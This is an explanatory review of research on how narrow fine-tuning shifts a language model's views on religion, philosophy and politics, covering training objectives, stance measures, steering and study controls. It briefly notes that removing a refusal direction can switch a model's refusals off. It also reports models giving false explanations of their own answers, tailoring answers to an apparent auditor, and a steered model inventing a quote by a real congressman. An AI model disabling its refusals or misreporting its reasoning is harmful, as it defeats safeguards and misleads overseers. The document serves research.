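# How narrow fine-tuning shifts a language model's unrelated religious, philosophical and political views

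## What fine-tuning is and what it means for a model to hold a view

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to make a general model more helpful, more cautious or more expert in one field, but it can also change what the model says about topics the examples don't cover. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 answers to economics questions. The model's answers about criminal justice then shifted in the same political direction as the economics answers, whether right or left.

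Narrow fine-tuning is fine-tuning on one topic, task or trait, and spillover is a change in the model's answers on topics absent from the fine-tuning data. Researchers have documented spillover most thoroughly for politics. There is much less work on religion, and less still on philosophical positions. To judge these findings, readers need to know what fine-tuning does to a model and what it could mean for a model to have a view on God or prisons.

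### From text predictor to assistant

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a huge body of text, so it continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

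The route from one to the other begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the weights until the model is more likely to produce those answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, write the quantity that training minimises as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

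Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $x$ and $y$ are a prompt and its example answer from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the model's probability of producing that whole answer after that prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the dataset. The minus sign makes the penalty larger for less probable answers. If the example answer has a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 4.6, and at a probability of 0.5 it is 0.7. This is the same next-token calculation as in base training, applied to chosen answers. The result is an instruction-tuned model, which answers as an assistant.

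SFT needs somebody to write the ideal answer. Raters often find it easier to say which of two answers is better, and preference optimisation makes use of such comparisons. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score answers as the raters would, and then adjust the assistant to earn high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the standard objective:

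$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first term is the average score $r_\phi$ that the reward model, with weights $\phi$, gives to the assistant's own answers. The formula then subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the SFT model from the start of this stage. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and is zero when the two agree. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, training could push the assistant toward answers that the reward model scores unreliably, or toward a single high-scoring reply.

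In the optimal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the reference model supports some policy in 10% of its answers and stays neutral in 90%, and the reward model scores support one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, support rises to 23%. With $\beta = 0.2$, it rises to 94%. A modest preference among raters can therefore become a near-uniform habit in the model if the penalty on drift, $\beta$, is small. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

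The preferences a model is trained on can come from very few people. To train OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used a team of about 40 contractors and about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage. They acknowledged that the result mostly reflected the preferences of those contractors and of the researchers. Training recipes have grown since then. Lambert puts Tülu 3 at roughly a million supervised fine-tuning examples and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some developers in 2026 train several specialist models and then distil them into one.

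Narrow fine-tuning usually starts from a model already trained as an assistant and uses far less data than that earlier training, often a few hundred examples or fewer. Many of the experiments use the method introduced in *LoRA* (2021), which freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices added to each layer.

The SFT penalty averages only over $\mathcal{D}$, and the KL penalty compares the assistant with its reference only on prompts from $\mathcal{D}$, so neither covers topics outside the training set. A model being trained on economics can therefore change its answers about prisons by any amount without increasing either penalty. Some change is likely, because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. It is harder to explain why the change should follow a pattern, as it did with GPT-4.1.

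### Views, stances and three kinds of shift

A language model's view is what it tends to say when asked about religion, philosophy, morals or politics. The word implies nothing about inner belief. Bhatia and colleagues give the same warning about their term "values", which they use to analyse behaviour without ascribing intentions to the system.

A stance is narrower: the position that one answer takes on a topic, which may be support, neutral or oppose. Bhatia and colleagues illustrate it with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" An answer of "yes" counts as opposing, because the label refers to the topic, immigration, and not to the wording of the question. "What is the current immigration rate?" asks for a fact and elicits no stance. Their definition of a model's position on a topic $T$ then comes down to an average:

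$$v_\theta(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}_T,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[p(s\mid x,y,T)\right]$$

The model answers each question in $\mathcal{X}_T$, the set of questions on the topic. The score for a stance $s$ is the average, over these questions, of the estimated probability $p$ that the model's answer has that stance. The three stances' scores sum to one. As Bhatia and colleagues concede, the scores don't distinguish opposing immigration for economic reasons from opposing it for cultural ones.

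Whether a model's views have changed can also depend on the form of answer used to judge them. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), fine-tuning on multiple-choice survey answers changed how models answered other multiple-choice questions but made no discernible difference to their free-form answers.

Even with the form fixed, "the model's view shifted" can mean different things. The model's position may have changed, it may have become more or less likely to state any position, or it may have lost coherence, so that its answers vary widely and no longer fit the reasons it gives. The invented figures below show how each might look for a model that stays neutral nine times in ten before fine-tuning.

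| | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Support among answers that take a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8% | 90% | 2% | 80% |
| Changed position | 2% | 90% | 8% | 20% |
| Changed willingness | 72% | 10% | 18% | 80% |
| Lost coherence | 34% | 32% | 34% | 50% |

The change in the model's willingness to take a side increases support by far the most, from 8% to 72%, even though the balance between the sides stays the same. This is still a real change for the person asking, since the model now endorses the policy nine times as often. But it needs a different explanation, and probably a different remedy, than a switch from one side to the other would.

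Training can make a model more or less willing to take a stance. *TuCo* (2025), which uses test items about politics, morality and religion, notes that pre-trained models display weaker stances than their fine-tuned versions. But in an experiment by Bhatia and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning on real chatbot conversations raised one small model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points.

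Lost coherence is harder to spot, because the figures in the bottom row could also describe a model with evenly divided opinions, so one has to read the answers. Terry (2026) read them in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, after training two copies of an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on fewer than a hundred examples each. In these examples, the model only named a favourite team. One copy learned to favour teams from coastal states and the other teams from the American South. When asked to rate their support for gay marriage from 0 to 9, both sometimes answered 1, whereas the original model answered 9 with near certainty.

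Terry then asked the models to explain ratings that differed sharply from the original model's, and sorted the explanations into justifications, contradictions, reversals, non-answers and incoherent text. Some replies justified the low rating for gay marriage. Others contradicted a rating of 1 by arguing that marriage equality is a basic human right, or reversed it ("My response should have been a 9"). One incoherent explanation, for a rating on abortion, included the words "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

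Terry suggests that the models may largely have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denies having any before it explains its answers. That fits the training data, which consist entirely of blunt preferences, but it fits the ratings less well. The original model rated gay marriage 9 almost every time despite denying that it had opinions, so it already expressed a position when asked for a number. For that question, at least, lost coherence seems to explain much of the change better. A fluent justification would not settle the matter either, because language models can give plausible but false explanations of their own answers.

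### When a topic counts as unrelated

A developer can check whether a topic is absent from a dataset. Graham and colleagues filtered their data by keyword and reviewed it by hand to confirm that the economics answers stayed on economics. Even if no answer discusses prison sentences, the answers can still carry information about them, because how people write about capital gains tax tends to correlate with how they write about prisons. A network trained to predict human text becomes more accurate by learning these patterns, and earlier research that Graham and colleagues cite found that language models do reproduce the links between demographic groups and their opinions.

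So topics that a developer lists separately may be related in human writing, some more closely than others. Graham and colleagues chose their test categories with this in mind. Criminal justice is fairly close to economics, since both are common subjects of party politics, while holiday plans and food are further away. As a control, they asked questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, and the answers barely changed after fine-tuning.

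In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) study topics at the near end of this scale. They treat race and the economy as unrelated, and report that training a model on race shifts its stances on the economy. Other topics moved a little even when they altered only the parts of a network they had tied to a single topic, which they suspected was due to a slight overlap between the topics in their dataset.

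Religion raises the same difficulty. The religion category in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* covers religious beliefs and practices and how they relate to politics and family values. If training on religion changed a model's answers on family policy, that change would therefore be partly within the training topic. In that paper, fine-tuning on any one survey topic brought the models' answers closer to those of human respondents on virtually all the others. Because the effect was so uniform, it may come less from links between topics than from something all surveys share, such as the way respondents spread their answers over the options.

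A topic is "unrelated" to the training data only in the sense that the data neither mention it nor logically imply a position on it. A shift in the model's views on such a topic is more surprising the further apart that topic and the training topic are in ordinary human writing, but there is no agreed measure of that distance.

### Directions and steering

Some researchers look for shifts in a model's internal activity as well as in its answers. This activity consists of the long list of numbers that each layer produces while the model processes a prompt. A direction is a pattern in these numbers that stands for a concept or trait. *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual example, in which the difference between the activity for "king" and for "queen" lines up with the difference between "man" and "woman".

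For example, suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, which average (1.5, 2) over right-wing texts and (−1.5, −2) over left-wing ones. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). If a new prompt produces the activity (1, −2), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives its position along the direction: 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1, which is mildly left.

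Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activity while it answers. Adding three times (0.6, 0.8) gives (2.8, 0.4), whose position is +2, well to the right. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of the activity that lies along it, which leaves (1.6, −1.2), at position 0. Neither operation changes the part of the activity at right angles to the direction, which may carry other information. Both are temporary and don't change the weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so the same prompt can produce activity further along a direction without any steering.

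Researchers often find directions by comparing contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate". One direction controls much of a model's tendency to refuse requests, and adding or removing it can turn refusals on or off. In safety ablation, researchers study a model after removing the direction associated with refusing harmful requests.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to search for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose 32 layers each produce 4,096 numbers. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet at random, the difference between the party averages, as in the example above, ranked them correctly about 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for a direction that Tam fitted to the data.

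Steering along the fitted direction could reverse the model's stance. Given the prompt "Medicare for All would", the model praised a fairer and more effective system when Tam steered it left, and predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" when Tam steered it right. The model attributed the second quote to a real congressman, but Tam could find no source for it. Removing the direction did not reliably produce neutral text, and the model then continued the same prompt with "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy". Tam suggests that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, that it may re-emerge in later layers, or that some of the lean may be spread through the weights where no single direction captures it.

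## How a shift in a model's views is measured

Researchers measure a shift by asking a model the same questions before and after fine-tuning and comparing the answers. The result depends on which questions they ask, how they turn each reply into a number, and which numbers they compare. A poor choice in any of these can hide a real shift or suggest a false one.

### Surveys on religion, minds and politics

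Most of the questions come from surveys written for people.

| Instrument | Content | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running US survey | Religion, values, feelings and much else | Differ by question |
| YouGov supernatural battery | 13 items, including ghosts, karma and astrology | Four, from "definitely does not exist" to "definitely does exist" |
| Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire (IDAQ) | Whether machines, animals and natural objects have minds | 0 to 10 |
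| OpinionQA | Questions from US opinion polls | Multiple choice |
| Political Compass Test | 62 propositions, 5 of them on religion | Four, with no neutral option |
| Free-form questions | Any topic | Any text, which a second model grades |

In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) used the GSS, the YouGov battery and the IDAQ to compare instruction-tuned models with the same models after safety ablation. Some of their 95 GSS items are poorly suited to a language model. The religion category asks how often respondents attend services and whether they had a bar or bat mitzvah, which a model can answer only by making up a personal history. The values category has five items, four of them about sacrificing oneself for a loved one, so a shift there is weak evidence of a change in moral views generally.

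The paper's question about God has a similar flaw. Its methods section describes a six-point scale from disbelief to certainty, but the printed prompt has four options that combine current belief with past belief. "I believe in God now, and I always have" scores higher than believing now but not before. A model's score for belief could therefore rise when only its answer about an imaginary past had changed.

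The IDAQ has questions such as "To what extent does the ocean have consciousness?" Kim and colleagues used 15 of its questions and added six in the same format about chatbots and humans. They also asked 500 US residents 18 of the 21 questions, which gives a human average for comparison.

OpinionQA measures whose opinions a model's answers resemble. Stanford HAI's *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) describes researchers using it to compare models with and without fine-tuning on human feedback. The Political Compass Test combines a model's answers into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to +10. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) points out that the test lacks the rigorous checks academic surveys go through, and that its makers don't publish the scoring rules.

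Free-form questions most resemble the way people ordinarily use chatbots. Bhatia and colleagues started from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. They removed the purely factual ones, rephrased statements as questions, and sampled 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion.

### Tests of philosophical positions

Researchers have rarely given models questionnaires on philosophical positions before and after training. The best-known questionnaire is the PhilPapers Survey, which asks professional philosophers about free will, moral realism (whether there are objective moral facts), personal identity and many other topics. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that David Freeborn gave the 2020 edition to several finished models. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey* describes an informal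 run on five models. Shi and Haupt used the survey to test whether models can simulate philosophers. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had a model impersonate more than 500 physicists and philosophers and respond to 30 statements about whether science describes reality. None of these projects tracked one model through training.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) tests eight finished models under different prompts with a 42-question survey. The survey includes questions on free will, moral standards, God and whether reality has a spiritual dimension. However, the paper compares a base model with its post-trained version using only the PI-18, a shorter inventory about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. One of the inventory's 18 statements, "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose", is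 close to a religious belief, but none concerns moral realism or personal identity.

The longer survey would also miss some philosophical shifts. On free will, a model must choose between "free will is real, at least for some behaviors" and "all behavior is determined". Many philosophers accept both, a position called compatibilism, but a model that adopted this position could not express it. On morality, the model must choose between objective truths and culturally constructed standards, which leaves out the view that there are no moral truths of any kind.

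In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) wrote 680 ambiguous and 687 clear scenarios about everyday moral choices and gave them to 28 models. A question such as "Should I tell a white lie?" tests what a model recommends, but not what it says morality is.

### Turning a reply into a number

The fastest method is to read the model's next-token probabilities without having it write an answer. For a question with ratings from 0 to 10, researchers keep only the probabilities of those eleven answers, rescale them to sum to one and take the weighted average. If a model gives 30% to a rating of 2, 50% to 3 and 20% to 6, its score is 3.3. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that having models write out their answers takes orders of magnitude more computing time.

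Rescaling the probabilities of "yes" and "no" so that they add up to 100% ignores the model's other possible responses. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 4%, "no" 1%, and other openings, such as "As an AI", the remaining 95%. After rescaling, the model appears to answer yes 80% of the time, although it would rarely do so in conversation.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to whole sentences in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They score six possible replies to a situation and treat the one with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. Comparing total probabilities instead would favour short replies, because each extra token lowers the total.

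In forced choice, the model writes its answer but is told to pick one of the listed options. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, researchers often repeat the question and record the share of each answer. Kim and colleagues repeated each question about minds 100 times. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave their worldview survey ten times and shuffled the options at every call, so that a tendency to pick the first one would not look like an opinion. If a model picks an option half the time, the standard error of that option's measured share is about 5 percentage points with 100 independent answers and 16 with ten.

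Researchers usually use another language model to judge free-form text. Bhatia and colleagues collected five answers to each question and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify each as support, neutral or oppose. They recorded the probability GPT-4o gave each label, so an answer on the borderline between neutral and support counts partly as both.

### Measures of change

These averaged judgements are the stance scores $v_\theta(T)_s$ defined earlier. Bhatia and colleagues define drift magnitude as the change in one stance's score between two checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, with weights $\theta_{\text{before}}$ and $\theta_{\text{after}}$:

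$$M_s(T) = v_{\theta_{\text{after}}}(T)_s - v_{\theta_{\text{before}}}(T)_s$$

If support for a policy rises from 20% to 50% of answers, its drift magnitude is +0.30. Drift time measures how early in training the change happens:

$$\eta_s(T) = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\eta^{\text{total}}$ is the number of training steps between the two checkpoints, and $\eta^{\text{ext}}$ is the number of steps until the score comes within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest value it reaches. If that takes 90 steps out of 1,000, the drift time is 0.09. Drift time means little when the drift magnitude is close to zero, because the highest or lowest value is then just noise.

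When the judge gives a numerical score instead of a stance, researchers usually report the average before-and-after difference. With $N$ questions and a judge's score $J$ for each answer, it is

$$\Delta J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[J(y_i^{\text{after}}) - J(y_i^{\text{before}})\right]$$

The average difference between answers before and after fine-tuning is easy to interpret but can hide changes. If half the answers move one point to the left and half one point to the right, the average difference is zero even though every answer has changed. Separate scores for each stance would reveal these changes.

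A different kind of measure is the distance between a model's answers and people's. Kim and colleagues use KL divergence, the quantity that limits drift in preference optimisation, but here it compares the human distribution $p$ with the model's distribution $q$ over the answer options $k$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% no, while a model answers yes 20% of the time. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If training moves the model to answering yes half the time, the divergence falls to 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02 nats, so the model's answers have moved 0.36 nats closer to people's.

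A model that answered at random would also score 0.02 on this question, so KL divergence can fall just as easily when a model becomes less coherent as when its views become more human-like. The measure also penalises certainty. A model that answers yes 95% of the time sides with the human majority, but its divergence is about 0.56, worse than that of the model that answered no 80% of the time. KL figures therefore need to be reported with the underlying answers. Kim and colleagues also report which way each answer moved.

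### What the Political Compass Test picks up

Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, examined what moves a model's score on the most popular political instrument. They took four small instruction-tuned models and fine-tuned a copy of each on eight datasets. These formed four pairs, each with one neutral and one political dataset for the same kind of task:

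- film reviews and news articles, for classification
- general conversations and political ones
- mathematics problems and political questions, for question answering
- scientific papers and political news, for summarising

The researchers then gave the test to the original and fine-tuned models, using ten question wordings and eight combinations of text-generation settings, which produced 2,693 complete results. Settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is, made little difference. Question wording clearly affected the economic scores of all four original models, and fine-tuning shifted most of the average scores.

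The neutral datasets shifted the scores about as often as the political ones. Across four models, four tasks and two scores, training on neutral text produced a statistically significant shift in 26 of 32 comparisons, and training on political text did so in 24 of 32. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the training data makes no difference to the outcome. Since mathematical formulae don't change people's politics, they doubt that the test measures political views.

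The paper's figures support only the narrower conclusion that political and non-political data produced shifts about equally often. The shifts differed in size or direction. General conversations moved Llama 3's social score by 0.8 points, while political conversations moved it 1.5 points in the opposite direction. Mistral's economic score moved 4.3 points after training on scientific summaries and 2.4 after training on political ones. The content therefore mattered, though not in any simple way. Not all the political datasets were partisan. One trained models to label news articles as left, right or centre, which gives no obvious push to either side.

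Kamal and colleagues also trained most versions only once. They trained three copies of each model on the scientific summaries, but the results they present comparing those copies cover summary quality, not politics. Some of the differences between datasets may therefore be due to chance. Even so, a change in a Political Compass score after training on political text is weak evidence of a political effect unless training on neutral text in the same format fails to produce the same change.

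### The dispute over forced choice

The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, which raises another problem. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave its propositions to ten models released in 2023 without insisting on a choice. Four models never picked an option, and the model that picked one most often still didn't about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 replies that didn't pick an option, 63 argued both sides, 22 argued one side and 6 refused to answer. Some models did choose when told that they had to, or that the person asking would otherwise lose their job. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes sides only under pressure, its choice is poor evidence of its political values.

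Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, argues that forced choice may create the left lean that many studies report. A model that would normally give arguments on both sides of a question, such as whether government should regulate corporations more, has to pick one side. Its default choices may happen to match what the test counts as left-wing. Tam gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and the model completed them with balanced text. Tam compared these results with other researchers' forced-choice findings, but did not present a forced-choice test of the same model. Tam therefore explains how the format could produce a left lean, but does not establish how much of the reported lean comes from it.

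*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends forced choice as consistent and practical for experiments with millions of responses, and cites earlier work in which models leaned the same way on many different political tests. Such a lean is less likely to be a quirk of one set of questions, though all the tests might share the same format problem. Forced choice can also reveal a lean that balanced answers hide. If a model seldom takes a side in its free answers, but mostly supports a policy when it does, it might choose support most of the time when it has to pick. That lean would affect a user who demands a one-word answer, but would rarely show in ordinary conversation.

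The format matters less when measuring a shift than when measuring a position, because subtracting the earlier score from the later one cancels any constant bias. The bias doesn't cancel if the training changes how the model handles the format, for example by making it more willing to pick an option. It is safest to use both formats, as *Framing the Narrative* (2026) does. If a shift appears only under forced choice, researchers should report it as a change in forced choices.

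### Wording, yes-saying and biased judges

Röttger and colleagues also tried ten near-identical ways of asking for an opinion. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view". It gave contradictory answers like these on 23 of the 62 propositions, and a Mistral model did so on 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but changing the wording moved them further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart.

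Newer or larger models may answer more consistently when questions are reworded. *MillStone* (2025) cites research that found large models consistent across paraphrases, sometimes more so than people. Lopez-Sola and colleagues reworded all 18 items of the PI-18, and the models' average scores moved by only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 5. But an average over several items can barely change even when individual answers do, so this result is less reassuring for a study that relies on a single question about God.

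A model may also tailor its answers to whoever seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares this to interviewer effects in human surveys, where people's answers depend on who questions them. Fine-tuning that makes a model more sycophantic could therefore change its political score without changing what it tells users in general.

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree with any statement. Questionnaires usually counter it by wording some items in reverse. On the PI-18, half the items about safety are reversed, so a model that strongly agreed with everything would score 2.5 out of 5, the midpoint. Only one of the five items about whether the world is alive is reversed, so the same model would score 4 on those. The YouGov battery and the IDAQ have no reversed items. If training made a model more likely to agree or give high ratings,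 it would appear to believe more strongly both in ghosts and that oceans are conscious. The IDAQ questions about human minds offer a partial check, since a general rise in ratings should raise those too.

A judge model has its own bias. If it treats progressive answers as neutral, it will misplace every answer in the same direction. Using the same judge before and after training removes much of this error, but not if training also changes the style of the answers and the judge responds to style. Bhatia and colleagues checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and found them consistent with human judgement, but that is only about nine per topic if they spread the checks evenly. The task is also hard for people. Two researchers on Röttger's team classified 100 replies by whether each argued one side, argued both, refused or did none of these, and they disagreed on 18.

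### Controls for a convincing study

Fine-tuning can change a score whatever the data contain, so the most important control is a second copy of the model trained on neutral data of the same length and format. Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone with a particular belief about themselves. In three models, training on neutral reactions to the same events raised the share of choices expressing the belief "I am worthy" by 14 to 24 percentage points. Training on reactions that expressed this belief raised the share by a further 5 to 17 points, and only this further rise measures the effect of the belief.

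Negative-control questions are test questions whose answers should stay the same if the shift really concerns religion or politics. Graham and colleagues asked about jigsaw puzzles, and Tam included a sentence about cooking steak. Kim and colleagues used a closer match when they studied directions inside a model, replacing questions about whether a robot has consciousness with ones about whether it has durability. The subject is still a robot but the attribute is no longer mental, so the comparison can distinguish a change in how the model treats minds from a change in how it treats robots.

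To claim spillover, researchers must also show that the test material is absent from the training data. Wu and colleagues found none of their 576 test replies word for word in the training set, and only 1.7% shared a run of five words with it. In six models, removing the test items most similar to the training data changed the results by at most 2.2 points.

Researchers should also train the model several times with different random seeds, the numbers that set chance elements such as the order of the examples. A thousand answers from one trained copy can show that copy's views precisely, but not whether training again on the same data would produce the same shift. Wu and colleagues used three seeds for four of their ten models and obtained similar results, with average shifts of 18 to 23 points towards the trained belief.

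The last control checks whether the model is still coherent. Repeating the survey shows how much a model's answers vary without further training. In Lopez-Sola and colleagues' worldview survey, two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, compared with 22% for two different models. A shift no larger than a model's ordinary variation is hard to interpret. Many researchers also run a general knowledge test. Kim and colleagues, for instance, limited the strength of their steering so that accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, fell by no more than four percentage points. Such a test detects a general breakdown but can miss contradictory opinions. A model might still answer chemistry questions correctly but rate gay marriage 1 out of 9 and then defend it as a human right, so researchers also need to ask for reasons and read them.

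## What training a general assistant does to its opinions

Researchers measure the effects of narrow fine-tuning against the opinions an assistant already has. General assistant training, which covers thousands of tasks, also changes a model's opinions, even though few of its examples are meant to teach them.

### Whose opinions human feedback favours

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used the OpinionQA survey questions to compare language models' opinions with those of the US public in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, an early and influential study. Models tuned on human feedback represented the public less well than models without that tuning. People who regularly attend religious services were among the groups whose opinions the models reflected poorly. The models are now several generations old, and comparing finished models can't show which part of the training caused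 the difference.

Reward models are an obvious suspect, since an assistant trained by RLHF learns to give the answers they score highly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, looked for opinions in seven openly available ones. A reward model only scores answers, so Elle paired each of 493 OpinionQA questions with every possible answer, recorded the scores $r$, and turned them into shares:

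$$P(c\mid q)=\frac{\exp(r(q,c))}{\sum_{c'}\exp(r(q,c'))}$$

Here $c$ is one answer to the question $q$, and the sum runs over all the possible answers. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The measure is based on how much of one set of shares would have to move, and how far along the ordered options, to match the other. Elle rescaled it so that 1 is a perfect match.

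How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on the model, but the ranking of groups was more stable. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.67 between pairs of reward models across all groups. It was also 0.67 for religions, and 0.44 for groups defined by how often people attend services. Certain religious groups ranked consistently low, as did people with more extreme political views. People with incomes under $30,000 ranked high, and the closest matches overall were people from the American South with less formal education. These results don't fit the simple claim that reward models favour educated, secular liberals.

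The groups' rankings may partly reflect the method. If a reward model gives all the answers to a question similar scores, the formula turns them into nearly equal shares, which will be closest to the answers of groups whose members disagree. Very liberal people, very conservative people and members of a strict church tend to answer more alike, so they would match poorly whatever the reward model favoured. The low rank of groups with extreme views fits this explanation.

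Under the standard RLHF objective, the size of a reward model's scores matters as well as how they rank answers. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty on drift, $\beta$, and so makes the assistant more one-sided. Elle therefore isn't quite right to argue that any two reward models that rank answers identically would train the same assistant, and that only the ranking matters in practice. Elle also tried telling the reward models to answer as a member of a given group, such as a religion, but they matched most groups better without the instruction. Elle did not train any assistants with these reward models, so the study doesn't show how much of their lean an assistant would pick up.

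### Supervised fine-tuning sets most stances

Bhatia and colleagues followed four base models through their training as assistants, asking each one 550 questions at regular intervals. Two were Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, and two were Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion. The questions cover 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty, climate change, gender, race, and religion and spirituality.

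Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT separately on two popular datasets that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. WildChat consists of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and they used about 256,000 examples from its English part. Alpaca consists of short tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, produced from 175 human-written examples. They used about 47,000 of the model-written tasks and answers.

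The two sets produced very different assistants. When asked whether abortion should be completely legal and free under any circumstances, the smaller Llama base model answered that it should be legal in the first three months and restricted after that. After training on WildChat, the model began "As an AI language model, I don't have personal opinions or beliefs" and summarised both sides. After training on Alpaca, it answered yes and argued for that position. The table gives the percentage-point change in each stance for this model.

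| Topic | WildChat: support | WildChat: neutral | WildChat: oppose | Alpaca: support | Alpaca: neutral | Alpaca: oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −30 | +73 | −43 | +15 | +10 | −25 |
| Religion and spirituality | −28 | +46 | −18 | +9 | −3 | −6 |
| Immigration | −12 | +38 | −26 | +15 | +1 | −15 |
| Death penalty | −17 | +48 | −31 | −7 | +4 | +4 |

Training on WildChat mainly made the model take sides less often, since support and opposition both fell on every topic. The same happened on religion in the other three models, where neutral answers rose by 33 to 47 points. The judge's label for this topic was "religion and spirituality beliefs", which covers much more than whether God exists. A model could become neutral about the value of prayer and about the existence of God for different reasons, and this score would not distinguish them.

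Most of these changes came very early. On immigration, neutral answers were close to their peak 9% of the way through training. Bhatia and colleagues report SFT drift times that are all multiples of roughly one eleventh, so 9% is the first checkpoint they tested, and the change may have happened even sooner.

The most likely reason is that the models copied the stances in their training data. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for examples similar to their test questions and had GPT-4o classify the stance of each. In WildChat, 62.8% of these examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 61.9% were supportive. GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, and a model trained on its conversations learned to do the same. The WildChat result therefore isn't clear evidence of spillover, because the dataset contains political discussions and the researchers did not train a version without them to see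 how much of the neutrality would remain.

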